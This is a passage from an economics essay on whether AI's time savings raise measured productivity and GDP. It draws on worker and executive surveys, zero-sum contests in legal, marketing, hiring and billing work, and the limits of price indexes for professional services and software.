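Self-reports can also be too low. Someone who uses AI to write a better report in the same time has saved no hours, but may have produced something more valuable. But most of these problems make the savings look larger than they are, so I would treat 2.2% of hours as closer to an upper limit than a central estimate of the time available for other work.

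### What do people do with the saved time?

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations that AI can help with, including accountants, lawyers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces to official records of each person's pay and hours.

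Among people who used AI chatbots, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they put more time into the same tasks AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. These answers don't rule out that much of the saved time becomes slack, because they show how many people used time in each way, not how many hours they spent on it. People could also give more than one answer, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they took longer breaks.

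Spending the saved time on other tasks doesn't necessarily increase output either, because AI creates some of those tasks. At workplaces that did nothing to promote AI, 12% of users said it had given them extra work, and 8% had taken on new kinds of task. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as marketing copy. 35% involved checking AI's output or making sure people used it properly, and about 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use.

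AI even creates work for people who don't use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. Most users say they spend the time they save on other tasks, but those tasks may not add output. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for AI-written homework, her students learn no more than before.

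Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They found no difference by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2% on either. The same was true for people who used AI every day and people who reported large time savings. Workplaces that encouraged AI didn't hire or lay off more people than others. Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the US, but workplaces that had adopted AI weren't responsible for the Danish fall. This weakens the argument that AI caused the American one.

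These results are consistent with real time savings. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported that users saved an average of 3% of their time and that little of the gain reached their pay. If employers passed on a quarter of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 0.75%, which is too small for the study to rule out. Recorded hours wouldn't change if people kept the same contracts.

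The study shows that the savings had not noticeably reduced recorded hours or jobs by the end of 2024. The saved time could have become extra output, better work or slack, but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't tell which, because their data on firms' finances stopped in 2022.

Employers may have trouble redirecting saved time they don't know about. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites a study in which nearly half of American workers used AI tools without telling their employer. In the Danish survey, people reported the largest benefits at workplaces that encouraged AI. Where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

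### Do executives see a gain?

If the saved time led to extra sales, senior managers should eventually notice. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. The average gain over that period was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

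In the United States the average was also below 0.3%. At about the same time, American workers reported saving 2% of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming's method would convert that into a productivity gain of about 1.6%, more than five times the gain implied by the executives' answers.

Some of the difference probably comes from slack and from extra work that adds little to sales. Some may arise because executives don't notice small changes. They chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted "no impact" as zero and any increase below 5% as 2.5%. If AI had raised sales per employee by 0.5% at every firm, most executives might reasonably have answered "no impact", and the survey would have missed nearly all of the gain.

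The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. If they are right, only about half of the productivity gain will come from producing more. The rest will come from employing fewer people, and will add to GDP only if the people they would otherwise have employed find other work.

A survey of American finance chiefs found a gap between the gains they perceived and the gains implied by their other answers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 executives how much AI had changed output per worker at their firms. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, and calculated:

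implied productivity growth = growth in revenue due to AI − growth in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its staff by 0.5%, for example, its implied productivity growth would be 1.5%. Implied growth averaged 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts implied 1.8% for 2026. Executives gave higher figures when they estimated gains in output per worker directly. Their direct estimates for 2025 were close to the implied gains for 2026, and so very roughly three times the implied gains for 2025.

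Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that revenue takes time to catch up and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. A firm may still be learning to use AI, or may not have found customers for the extra work it can do. This is plausible, but the 1.8% is a forecast, and executives who overestimate what AI has done may also overestimate what it will do. The same gap would appear if staff finished tasks sooner but took the saved time as slack. Lower prices would also produce it, because if a firm does 5% more work and cuts its prices by 5%, its revenue hardly changes, even though customers get more.

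The implied figure is also an indirect measure of output, because it comes from executives' estimates of how much AI changed revenue and employment rather than from company accounts. Revenue includes what a firm pays its suppliers, so it can rise faster than value added.

The survey gives some reason to expect extra output. Firms that used AI mainly to improve their products or reach more customers had larger implied gains, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2025 for each aim. Firms that wanted to reduce labour costs had no clear advantage. We would expect higher sales if saved time became output, although some of those sales may have come at the expense of rival firms.

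### What do the statistics show when someone finishes early?

When AI saves a salaried analyst time, her recorded hours usually stay the same whether she goes home early on full pay or sits idle at her desk. The saved time changes the statistics only if she uses it to produce more or works less unpaid overtime.

If everyone who used AI spent the saved time resting or left early on full pay, about 2.2% of American working hours would become free time, or about 50 minutes a week for the average full-time worker. Workers would benefit, but neither GDP nor measured productivity would rise.

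The table compares the main estimates. None of the worker or firm studies used firms' own sales records to measure what people produced with the time they saved.

| Study | Level | Estimated gain | Did researchers observe output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, re-analysed by Lijo | Task | Developers took 19 to 24% longer | Yes, finished software issues, but not their market value |
| GDPval, as reported by Lijo | Task | 11 to 28% of experts' time, including review | Yes, finished tasks, but not sales |
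| Bick and colleagues, United States, mid-2026 | Worker | 2.2% of all working hours | No |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark, 2024 | Worker and workplace | 3% of users' time; no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours | No |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries, 2025–26 | Firm | 0.29% in sales per employee over three years | No, executives estimated the effect on sales |
| Baslandze and colleagues, United States, 2025 | Firm | 0.6% in revenue per employee over one year; executives perceived more | No, executives estimated the effect on revenue |

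## Does more office work always add to what the economy produces?

People who save time with AI may use it to write more briefs, advertisements, reports and job applications. This extra work raises real GDP only if it leads to more or better final output, and the purpose of much office work is to beat a rival. Adair Turner (2018), in *Capitalism in the age of robots*, argued that technology could keep offices busy with such contests while measured productivity barely grew. Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, calls this work "distributive", because it helps decide who gets what. Turner (2025) applied the argument to generative AI. It has four steps:

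1. Firms and households pay for much office work to win a larger share of something, such as a market or a disputed sum of money.
2. Success depends on doing better than the other side, so no fixed amount of work is ever enough.
3. Once both sides have the same AI, each does more work and neither gains a lasting advantage.
4. The extra work therefore adds nothing to the goods and services people finally use.

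The second step also explains why AI might not put many lawyers out of work. A farm that becomes more productive eventually needs fewer workers, because people can only eat so much. But a lawyer can always research a case more thoroughly, and has a reason to if the other side is doing the same.

### Opposing law firms

Suppose two manufacturers are fighting over a patent worth $4 million. Each sells $20 million of goods a year to households, pays its law firm $1 million and buys nothing else. The law firms have no suppliers. GDP is the $40 million that households spend. The law firms' value added makes up $2 million of that, and the manufacturers' makes up the other $38 million.

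Both law firms then use AI to do twice as much research for the same fee. Each manufacturer is as likely to win as before, and households buy the same goods. Legal work for companies is an intermediate input, so GDP stays at $40 million.

The law firms could also do so much extra work that each bill rises to $1.5 million. Their combined value added would rise by $1 million and the manufacturers' would fall by $1 million, so GDP still wouldn't change. Turner notes that companies might instead raise their prices to cover the cost. If households bought the same goods, a 2.5% price increase would raise nominal GDP to $41 million, but real GDP would stay at $40 million. If the law firms hired people who would otherwise have produced $1 million of goods, real GDP would fall.

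The accounts treat legal work for a divorce differently, because the couple are final buyers. Suppose each spouse pays for $15,000 of legal work instead of $10,000, at the same hourly rate, and they divide their property as they would have anyway. If the extra $10,000 comes out of their savings and the lawyers had time to spare, nominal and real GDP both rise by $10,000. If the couple give up $10,000 of restaurant meals to pay for it, nominal GDP doesn't change. Either way, they get nothing for the extra money. Turner calls the effect of such work on GDP "somewhat arbitrary".

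### Competing marketing departments

Suppose two shoe companies each sell $50 million of shoes to households and spend $5 million on their own marketing staff. With AI, both marketing departments produce ten times as many advertisements. If households still buy $100 million of shoes, GDP doesn't change. If both companies also hire more marketing staff, their total pay bill rises and their profit falls by the same amount, so GDP is still unchanged.

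If only one company had AI, it might take $5 million of sales from the other. Managers at the company with AI could truthfully report that it had raised their sales by 10%, but GDP would be the same. If the losing company were foreign, though, some of the gain would add to GDP in the winner's country, because households there would be buying domestic shoes instead of imports.

In *Why AI may fail to unlock the productivity puzzle*, Martin compares this kind of marketing to the "cola wars". He expects the cost of competing to drive smaller firms out of the market, which would reduce competition and innovation.

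### What has AI done to job applications?

Some of the best evidence on such contests comes from hiring. In April 2023, the online marketplace Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes cover letters tailored to each job. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million applications for over 100,000 jobs.

The AI tool made cover letters much more closely tailored to the job, and workers submitted over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute. But employers soon paid less attention to tailoring and relied more on workers' past reviews. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and it weakened even for letters written without the tool. Wages and the shares of jobs filled and completed showed no clear change.

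The letters improved while the number of completed jobs didn't rise, which is close to what Turner's argument implies. But the study covers only the first few months, on a site where past reviews are easy to see and workers can send only a limited number of applications.

Employers have far more applications to read. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) reported that recruiters handled about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. If each takes three minutes to read, screening has gone from 5 hours per hire to about 14.5, and the employer still hires one person. In a Robert Half survey reported in People Matters' *67% of HR leaders say AI-generated resumes are slowing the hiring process*, one in five American personnel managers said AI-written applications had delayed hiring by more than two weeks. AI is only one cause of the increase.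 One-click application buttons also make applying easier, and a weak job market gives people more reason to apply.

Employers can waste applicants' time too. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which some employers on an online job site received AI-written drafts of their job advertisements. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires didn't rise. Many of the additional advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring. Wiles and Horton estimate that the cost to jobseekers was six times the value of the time employers saved. GDP doesn't count that cost because applying for jobs is unpaid.

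### Lawsuits and hospital bills

For years, people represented themselves in about 11% of civil cases in American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that this share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding cases brought by prisoners. The cases weren't ending any sooner, and by mid-2025 the number of court filings and orders in their first 180 days was 158% above its level before generative AI. In a sample of complaints, the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

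Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy also call their findings descriptive. But the pattern across types of case fits AI being the cause. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-representation increased most in suits that need a lot of drafting, and by only 0.5 percentage points in intellectual property cases.

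Some of these people may be getting a hearing they couldn't have afforded before, which would be a benefit. So far there is little sign that they win more often. *The New Pro Se* found that complaints flagged as AI-written cited more sources than others, but courts were more likely to dismiss them.

Hospitals and insurers are in a similar contest over bills. Hospitals use AI to choose the billing codes that describe a patient's condition, and insurers use it to challenge those codes. "The bots battling the bots is a real thing," the chief executive of one insurer told Becker's. According to HealthLeaders, an insurers' association estimated that inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and that a fifth of the increase came from more intensive coding without more care. That would be about 1.8 percentage points. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association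 (AHA) calls such claims unsubstantiated and points to other causes, including older patients. Both associations have money at stake.

If the insurers are right, this contest raises nominal GDP, because the national accounts include insured hospital care in household consumption. Real GDP shouldn't change, since patients receive the same treatment. But if statisticians mistake the costlier codes for more treatment, measured real GDP will rise too.

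### Can a contest be useful?

The main objection to Turner is that people outside a contest can benefit from it. A court that hears better arguments from both sides may reach a better verdict, and advertisements can help customers find products that suit them. Turner accepts that many activities are partly creative and partly distributive.

Cover letters used to be a contest of this useful kind. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) also studied Freelancer.com and found that employers could once learn something about applicants from a tailored letter, because more able workers found tailoring easier. They then simulated a market in which letters revealed nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%. So AI can do worse than make both sides' efforts cancel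 out, because it can destroy information that the contest used to produce.

Cui and colleagues found no drop in the number of completed jobs, although their figures don't show whether a different applicant would have done the work better. Relying on past reviews also makes it harder for beginners to get started.

AI can also make applications more informative. In *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) gave a random group of jobseekers software that corrected the writing in their résumés. These jobseekers were 8% more likely to be hired than those without the software, and their employers were just as satisfied as the employers of the other group. The software didn't write the résumés for them, so employers could still learn something about applicants from their writing. But the experiment doesn't show that total hiring would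 rise by 8% if everyone had the software, because some of these jobseekers may have been hired in place of other applicants.

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that the benefits of an arms race in legal work reliably exceed its costs. A company can win a good settlement by making the case expensive for its opponent, without improving its own arguments. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016. Some legal scholars think the added pages deal with real risks, while others say German contracts work about as well with fewer words.

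### Could both sides spend less?

If AI makes legal research cheaper, the two manufacturers could do the same amount of it and save money. Whether they would is less certain. In a standard economic model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total work:

chance of winning = own work ÷ (own work + rival's work)

Let V be the value of the prize and c the cost of a unit of work. When both sides do the same amount, one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by about 1 ÷ (4 × own work). Each side keeps adding work until the expected gain equals the cost:

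V ÷ (4 × own work) = c

Each side therefore spends V ÷ 4, whatever c is. In the patent dispute, that is $1 million each. If AI halves the cost of research, each side does twice as much of it and spends the same amount.

If the court instead limited the manufacturers to as much legal work as before, each would spend only $0.5 million. Their value added would rise by $1 million in total, and the law firms' would fall by the same amount. GDP would then rise if the lawyers used their free time to produce something else.

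Courts often set such limits on the length of filings. To discourage careless job advertisements, Emma Wiles has similarly suggested charging employers 10 cents or a dollar to post an ad, according to MIT Sloan.

Past experience isn't encouraging when this kind of work has no limits. Digital search made it easier to find documents for a lawsuit, but there were also far more documents to search, and each side could demand them from the other. Curl and colleagues report that large American companies' average spending on major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. They caution that the evidence isn't good enough to say how much of the increase was due to digitization.

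### A test for extra work

We can tell useful extra work from work that cancels out by asking whether anyone outside the contest gets more or better output because of it.

If a hospital employee uses AI to find a better-paid code for the same treatment, the economy doesn't produce more, because the patient's care doesn't change. A lawyer who uses AI to write wills for twice as many families clearly does add to output, because more families have a will and there is usually no opponent whose work offsets the lawyer's.

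Marketing is harder to judge. If a shoe company's AI-written descriptions help people with wide feet find shoes that fit, customers are better off, though GDP may miss the improvement if the price of the shoes stays the same. If the descriptions only persuade people to switch between two nearly identical shoes, nobody outside the two companies gains.

### How much office work is like this?

There is no good estimate of how much work goes into competing over shares of output rather than adding to it. In Project Syndicate's *The Zero-Sum Economy*, Turner calls the amount "inherently difficult" to measure because many jobs combine both kinds of work. He cites figures showing that management and administration account for 17.6% of American jobs and 30% of pay, and says these functions probably involve a lot of competition over shares. But they also include payroll, scheduling and other work that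 a firm would need even if it had no rivals.

Turner also discusses the anthropologist David Graeber's claim that as much as 30% of work is in pointless jobs, but a job can feel worthwhile without adding to what the economy produces. A charity fundraiser, for example, may find her work worthwhile even if it only diverts donations from another charity.

How much AI adds to GDP depends largely on how much of the time it saves goes into contests. Contests would have to take up nearly all of that time to eliminate the possible 1.7% productivity gain implied by the survey of American workers, and the evidence from hiring, courts and hospital billing doesn't show anything on that scale.

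## Can the statistics tell cheaper professional services from fewer of them?

Suppose an accounting firm's revenue from audits falls by 40%. Its clients may be buying 40% fewer audits at the old price, which means the firm is producing less. Or AI may have made each audit 40% cheaper, with clients buying as many as before and the firm's output unchanged. Statisticians need information besides revenue to tell which has happened.

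Statisticians can tell cheaper chairs or steel from fewer of them by tracking the price of a chair or a tonne of steel. Legal, accounting and consulting work has no such natural unit. The IMF's *Producer Price Index Manual*, a guide for statistical agencies, explains that each legal case needs a different mix of senior and junior staff and a different combination of services. Lawsuits are especially hard to price when the lawyer's fee is a share of the money recovered, because the price then depends on who wins. Statisticians therefore don't try to count cases or audits, and their estimate of the quantity depends on the accuracy of the price index they use.

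### Three ways to price work without a unit

The simplest method is to track fixed fees. Many lawyers charge a set price for routine work, such as a simple will or a patent registration, and statisticians can ask the same firm every quarter what it charges for the same job. Where the fee depends on the value of a property, they ask about a property worth, say, $200,000, and raise that value as property prices rise. This method is cheap and compares prices for the same service, but in most countries fixed fees may bring in only a small part of law firms' revenue.

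Statisticians can also use model pricing, in which they describe an imaginary job and ask firms what they would charge for it. One Australian model involves a company that has received a formal demand for a debt it disputes. Its lawyer meets the managing director, studies the documents for two days and writes to the creditor's lawyers. When they refuse to back down, the lawyer prepares the papers to ask a court for an injunction. Each firm surveyed reports what it would currently charge for exactly this work.

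The IMF expects model pricing to produce reliable indexes if statisticians do it properly, but the method is expensive. Statisticians have to develop the models with lawyers and revise them as legal practice changes. The firms have to price the imaginary case again every period, and some may refuse or answer without much thought.

A cheaper method is to track hourly rates. Law firms keep precise timesheets and have standard rates for partners, associates and juniors, so they can easily report these rates. Statisticians can also track hourly rates for accountants and advertising agencies. The method assumes that when hourly rates rise by 5%, clients' bills for the same work do too. The IMF warns that this may not hold when better technology reduces the hours a job takes.

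### One audit, two estimates

Suppose an audit takes 100 hours and the accounting firm charges $200 an hour, so the client pays $20,000. With AI, an equally good audit takes 60 hours. The hourly rate stays at $200 and the bill falls to $12,000.

| | Before AI | After AI, hourly-rate index | After AI, model index updated for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Client's bill | $20,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
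| Price index | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Real output | $20,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Real output per hour | $200 | $200 | $333 |

Suppose AI lets an accounting firm bill 40% fewer hours for an audit at the same hourly rate. Statisticians who track the hourly rate will find no change in price and conclude that the firm produced 40% less. If they track the price of the whole audit instead, they will find that the price fell by 40% and output didn't change. The second method is right because the client got one audit both times.

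Output per hour rises by 67% with the model index and not at all with the hourly-rate index. For a firm that bills by the hour, the hourly-rate method always has this result:

real output = (hours × new rate) ÷ (new rate ÷ old rate) = hours × old rate

The new rate cancels out, so measured output grows only as fast as billed hours, however much faster the staff work. The Voorburg Group, an international group of statisticians who work on service prices, warned in 2016 that time-based methods can push measured productivity growth towards zero. In practice it may not reach zero, because statisticians often combine several methods within an industry and firms don't bill every hour their staff work.

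The accounting firm might also raise its rate, since its staff now get more done per hour. At $250 an hour, the audit costs $15,000, 25% less than before AI. An hourly-rate index would rise by 25%, and measured output would again fall by 40%.

The method is more accurate when the firm keeps the saving. If it still charges the same fixed $20,000 for the audit, its revenue and standard hourly rate don't change, and even an hourly-rate index gives the right quantity. The error arises when clients pay less because the work takes less time, as the big banks have been demanding of their law firms.

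Before generative AI, the choice of pricing method made a modest difference. O’Mahony’s *An audit of Services Producer Price Indices in OECD countries* describes her study with Lea Samek of 31 price indexes for business services across 16 countries, with data up to 2017. After they allowed for differences between countries and industries, indexes that used model pricing rose 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than those that used time-based methods. Correcting for this might have raised measured TFP growth in British professional and support services from about 1.8% to 2% a year between 2005 and 2015.

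A gap of that size would appear if the hours needed for a typical job fell by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. AI could make them fall much faster. If it cut those hours by 5% in one year and firms passed the full saving on to clients, a time-based index would overstate price growth by about 5 percentage points, more than ten times the earlier gap.

### Do consultancies update the hours?

The United States has a rule for consulting that should avoid this problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services* describes the method, which dates from January 2007. The bureau selects real contracts from each consultancy and records the hours that each type of consultant worked on them. Every month the consultancy reports its current hourly rates and its "realization rate", which is the revenue it would actually receive as a share of what it would get by billing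 all its time without discounts. Leaving out travel and other expenses:

price = hours × hourly rates × realization rate

Suppose a contract took 20 hours of a partner's time at $400 an hour and 80 hours of an analyst's at $150. The full charge is $20,000, and with a realization rate of 90% the price is $18,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally keeps the hours in its model fixed from month to month. But if the same service starts to require a different number of hours, the bureau updates the model and counts the result as a price change. If AI halves the analyst's time, the price falls by 30%, to $12,600.

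The rule is sound, but it depends on the consultancy reporting the change. The person filling in the form can look up an hourly rate, but she has to estimate how long an old project would take today. If she raises the rates by 5% and leaves the hours alone, she reports a contract price of $18,900 instead of the correct $13,230. The official index would then show a 5% increase when the price had fallen by 26.5%.

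She could also get the right price without changing the hours in the model. The client would now pay $12,600, which is 63% of the $20,000 that the original 100 hours would cost at full rates. If she reports 63% as the realization rate, the price falls by the correct 30%. But a consultancy would more naturally compare its revenue with the hours it now works. Those 60 hours cost $14,000 at full rates, so the realization rate is still 90%. If she reports 90% and leaves the model at 100 hours, the index won't change.

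Statisticians can also make the opposite mistake and treat a reduced service as a cheaper one. A consultancy might spend 60 hours instead of 100 because it has dropped most of the interviews with the client's staff. The client then gets a worse report, so real output should fall. But if the consultancy tells statisticians that the service now requires fewer hours, they will record a price cut instead.

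Outsiders can't easily tell how often consultancies make these updates. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the index for management and technical consulting fell 9.3%, from 132.187 in July 2026 to 119.861 in August. A few large consultancies could have caused this drop by updating their hours to account for AI, but they could also have cut their rates or given bigger discounts. The September figure was identical to August's to three decimal places, which suggests that most consultancies repeated their August answers.

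### When do the errors cancel?

Errors in these price indexes distort GDP much less than they distort the figures for particular industries, because many clients of professional firms are companies. When the client is a company, an error in the seller's figures comes with an opposite error in the buyer's, as we saw in Case C.

Suppose a furniture manufacturer buys the audit. The accounting firm is its only supplier and has no suppliers of its own. The manufacturer sells $100,000 of chairs to households both before and after AI, at unchanged prices. When the audit bill falls from $20,000 to $12,000, $8,000 of nominal value added moves from the accounting firm to the manufacturer.

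Statisticians estimate real value added by deflating a firm's sales and purchases separately, then subtracting the purchases from the sales. The table shows real value added after the introduction of AI, calculated with each price index.

| | Correct index (price down 40%) | Hourly-rate index (no price change) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm's real value added | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Manufacturer's real sales | $100,000 | $100,000 |
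| Manufacturer's real purchases | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Manufacturer's real value added | $80,000 | $88,000 |
| Real GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With the hourly-rate index, statisticians understate the accounting firm's output by $8,000. They also conclude that the manufacturer made the same chairs with 40% less auditing, so they overstate its value added by $8,000. Real GDP is correct, but the gain appears in the wrong industry. The manufacturer appears 10% more productive, although nothing in its factory has changed, and the accounting firm appears no more productive than before.

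The size of the error makes no difference to the total:

real GDP = (audit bill ÷ index) + (chairs − audit bill ÷ index) = chairs

When statisticians add up GDP from spending instead, they don't use the price of the audit, because they only have to deflate spending on the chairs.

The two errors match because statisticians use the same index for the seller and the buyer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes in its detailed data that every industry pays the same price for a given product, as Highfill and Samuels (2026), who work there, explain in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. The assumption may be wrong for individual buyers, since a large bank can probably negotiate lower legal fees than a small manufacturer, but it keeps the errors from adding up to a large mistake in GDP.

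The error does reach GDP when the service goes to a final use, as with the families in Case C. Suppose the accounting firm sells its audit to a foreign company, while the manufacturer still sells $100,000 of chairs at home and buys no audit. Real GDP should stay at $120,000, but with the hourly-rate index it falls to $112,000.

Imports have the opposite effect. If the manufacturer buys the audit from abroad and the index misses the price cut, statisticians underestimate real imports by $8,000 and therefore overestimate real GDP by $8,000.

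For services produced at home, we can approximate the effect on growth as:

error in real GDP growth ≈ −(final sales as a share of GDP × error in price growth)

Suppose domestic firms' sales of professional services equal 8% of GDP, but only a quarter of those sales, or 2% of GDP, go to final buyers. If the price index overstates price growth by 5 points, statisticians will understate real GDP growth by 0.1 points. Applying the error to all the sales would give 0.4 points, four times the correct figure.

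O'Mahony expects that correcting the price indexes would affect productivity much less in the British economy as a whole than in professional and support services, because those services make up only about 12% of GDP. But the indexes in her study cover sales between businesses, so much of the error should cancel out and the effect should be even smaller.

Custom software is an important exception, because it counts as investment even when a company buys it. According to the IMF, statisticians have used hourly rates to price programming services, and the cost of inputs such as programmers' pay to price software that organisations write for themselves. Neither method accounts for programmers becoming faster. If AI lets a contractor write a program in 600 hours instead of 1,000, statisticians face the same problem as with the audit, but this time GDP also leaves out the output they miss. They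 could instead try to measure how much a program does for its users, in units called function points, but the IMF notes that these can be subjective and hard to estimate.

### "Dark output" and the price of a will

In a May 2026 essay, SemiAnalysis used the term "dark output" for the value that AI creates but official statistics miss or badly distort. One example is a basic will, which better technology made cheaper over about 30 years, from $400 to $150, or roughly 3% a year. AI could now lower the price from $150 to $0.50 in a single year. SemiAnalysis argues that the slow decline biased the statistics only slightly, but that a fall of more than 99% makes the will disappear from them.

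Suppose a million families a year each stop paying a lawyer $150 for a will and spend $0.50 on AI instead. Their total spending falls from $150 million to $0.5 million. If statisticians treated the two kinds of will as the same product, they would record a 99.7% price cut and no change in real output. But a price index for legal services tracks what lawyers charge, and the lawyers who still write wills may still charge $150. If so, the index would show no price cut, and the statistics would record the fall in spending on lawyers as a fall in real output.

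Statisticians would then record $150 million less legal work and $0.5 million more AI services. If the AI-written wills are as good as the lawyers', measured real GDP would be $149.5 million too low. The error would be the same size if the lawyers found equally productive work elsewhere, because measured GDP would stay flat when it should have risen. But if the AI-written wills are more likely to fail in court, part of the recorded decline is real.

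Other parts of the argument are weaker. SemiAnalysis says that legal services have no unit, but the IMF gives a simple will as an example of a service with a fixed fee that statisticians can track. The difficulty with wills arises when customers switch to a new kind of supplier. SemiAnalysis also expects surveys to show higher average prices once AI takes over the simplest documents. That would happen if statisticians averaged all of a lawyer's bills, but a fixed-fee index compares the price of a simple will with its earlier price, so a change in the mix of work doesn't raise the index.

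The essay also describes the consumer price index for legal services, which by September 2024 was 4.6 times its 1987 level, as effectively an index of employment costs. That would be fair if the index tracked only hourly rates. But an index that tracks fixed fees falls when those fees fall, whatever happens to lawyers' pay.

If a company uses $0.50 of AI to draft a contract instead of paying a lawyer $150, the problem mostly disappears from GDP, as it did with the $10,000 personnel service.

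SemiAnalysis expects more dark output to come eventually from work that nobody would have paid for before AI, such as extra literature reviews that cost $2 each instead of $2,000. Valuing these reviews at the old price would overstate their worth. A company that orders 50 hasn't gained $100,000 of research, because it wouldn't have paid $2,000 for each. Each one is worth at least $2 to the company, or it wouldn't have ordered it, but it may not be worth much more.

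The essay's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over. SemiAnalysis itself describes it as exposed labour, not missing output. In most of the evidence it collected, AI helped workers without replacing them. SemiAnalysis sells AI market research and tracks these tasks for paying subscribers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading investors that official figures miss much of what AI does.

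### What have measured prices done?

If AI makes services cheaper and statisticians notice, official prices should rise more slowly in industries that use more AI. Highfill and Samuels looked for this pattern in data on 61 private industries. They used a Census Bureau survey to identify the quarter of industries that used AI most, and compared 2022 and 2023 with earlier years back to 1997. Relative to other industries, prices in the heavy AI-using industries rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than their earlier trends implied.

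Highfill and Samuels don't claim AI caused this. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so few offices could have used generative AI for much of the period. Inflation was also unusually high and affected some industries far more than others. When they identified heavy users from 2018 data instead, Highfill and Samuels got broadly the same result. This makes the finding more robust, but it also suggests these industries may have differed from the rest for reasons unrelated to generative AI.

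Even if AI slowed price growth, the price indexes may not have captured faster work. Highfill and Samuels found that labour costs contributed less to price growth in the industries that used AI most. Where statisticians track hourly rates, slower pay growth can make the index rise more slowly even if they miss every hour that AI saves.

Legal services don't appear to be getting cheaper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* for legal services rose 6.3% in the year to October 2026, from 192.1 to 204.2. Most of the rise came in January, when the index jumped 5%, possibly because many firms introduced new hourly rates at the start of the year. Clients may be paying more for the same work, but if hourly rates rose by 6.3% and the hours needed for a typical matter fell by 10%, they would be paying 4.3% less. Accounting prices, by contrast, fell 1.5% between January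 and May 2026, according to the Bureau.

There is better evidence of an error in consumer software prices, where it does affect GDP. The official index for software and accessories fell by about 5% a year for 25 years. Between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose by about 20%, an annual rate of 73%. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, estimates that a quarter to well over half of what this rise added to core inflation, which excludes food and energy, may be measurement error.

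Some of the error comes from flash drives. The Bureau of Economic Analysis deflates household spending on software with a consumer price index that also covers flash drives and blank discs, although the bureau's software spending category includes neither. The boom in AI data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, and Barbarino and colleagues found that the average price of best-selling flash drives had risen by about 70% since November. They attribute about a quarter of the index's increase to these accessories. That estimate comes from a statistical model that fits the data fairly poorly, and using weights from a household spending survey would reduce it to about a tenth.

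The rest of the suspected error is in the price of the software itself. Price collectors follow the same product from month to month and make no explicit adjustment for quality. If a company adds an AI assistant to its spreadsheet program and raises the subscription price, the index treats the whole increase as inflation. Companies may also raise prices because customers are using the AI features more, in which case part of the increase pays for a larger quantity.

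To estimate how much quality had improved, Barbarino and colleagues compared older and newer AI models on 117 benchmark results and found an average gain of 39.4%. They then assumed that consumer software had improved by a quarter as much as the models. Making this adjustment and removing the accessories lowers annual price growth from 73% to 22%. If software improved by half as much as the models, price growth falls to 1%. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a better spreadsheet is worth to a family, so the quality adjustment is much less certain than the fact that flash drives are in the wrong index.

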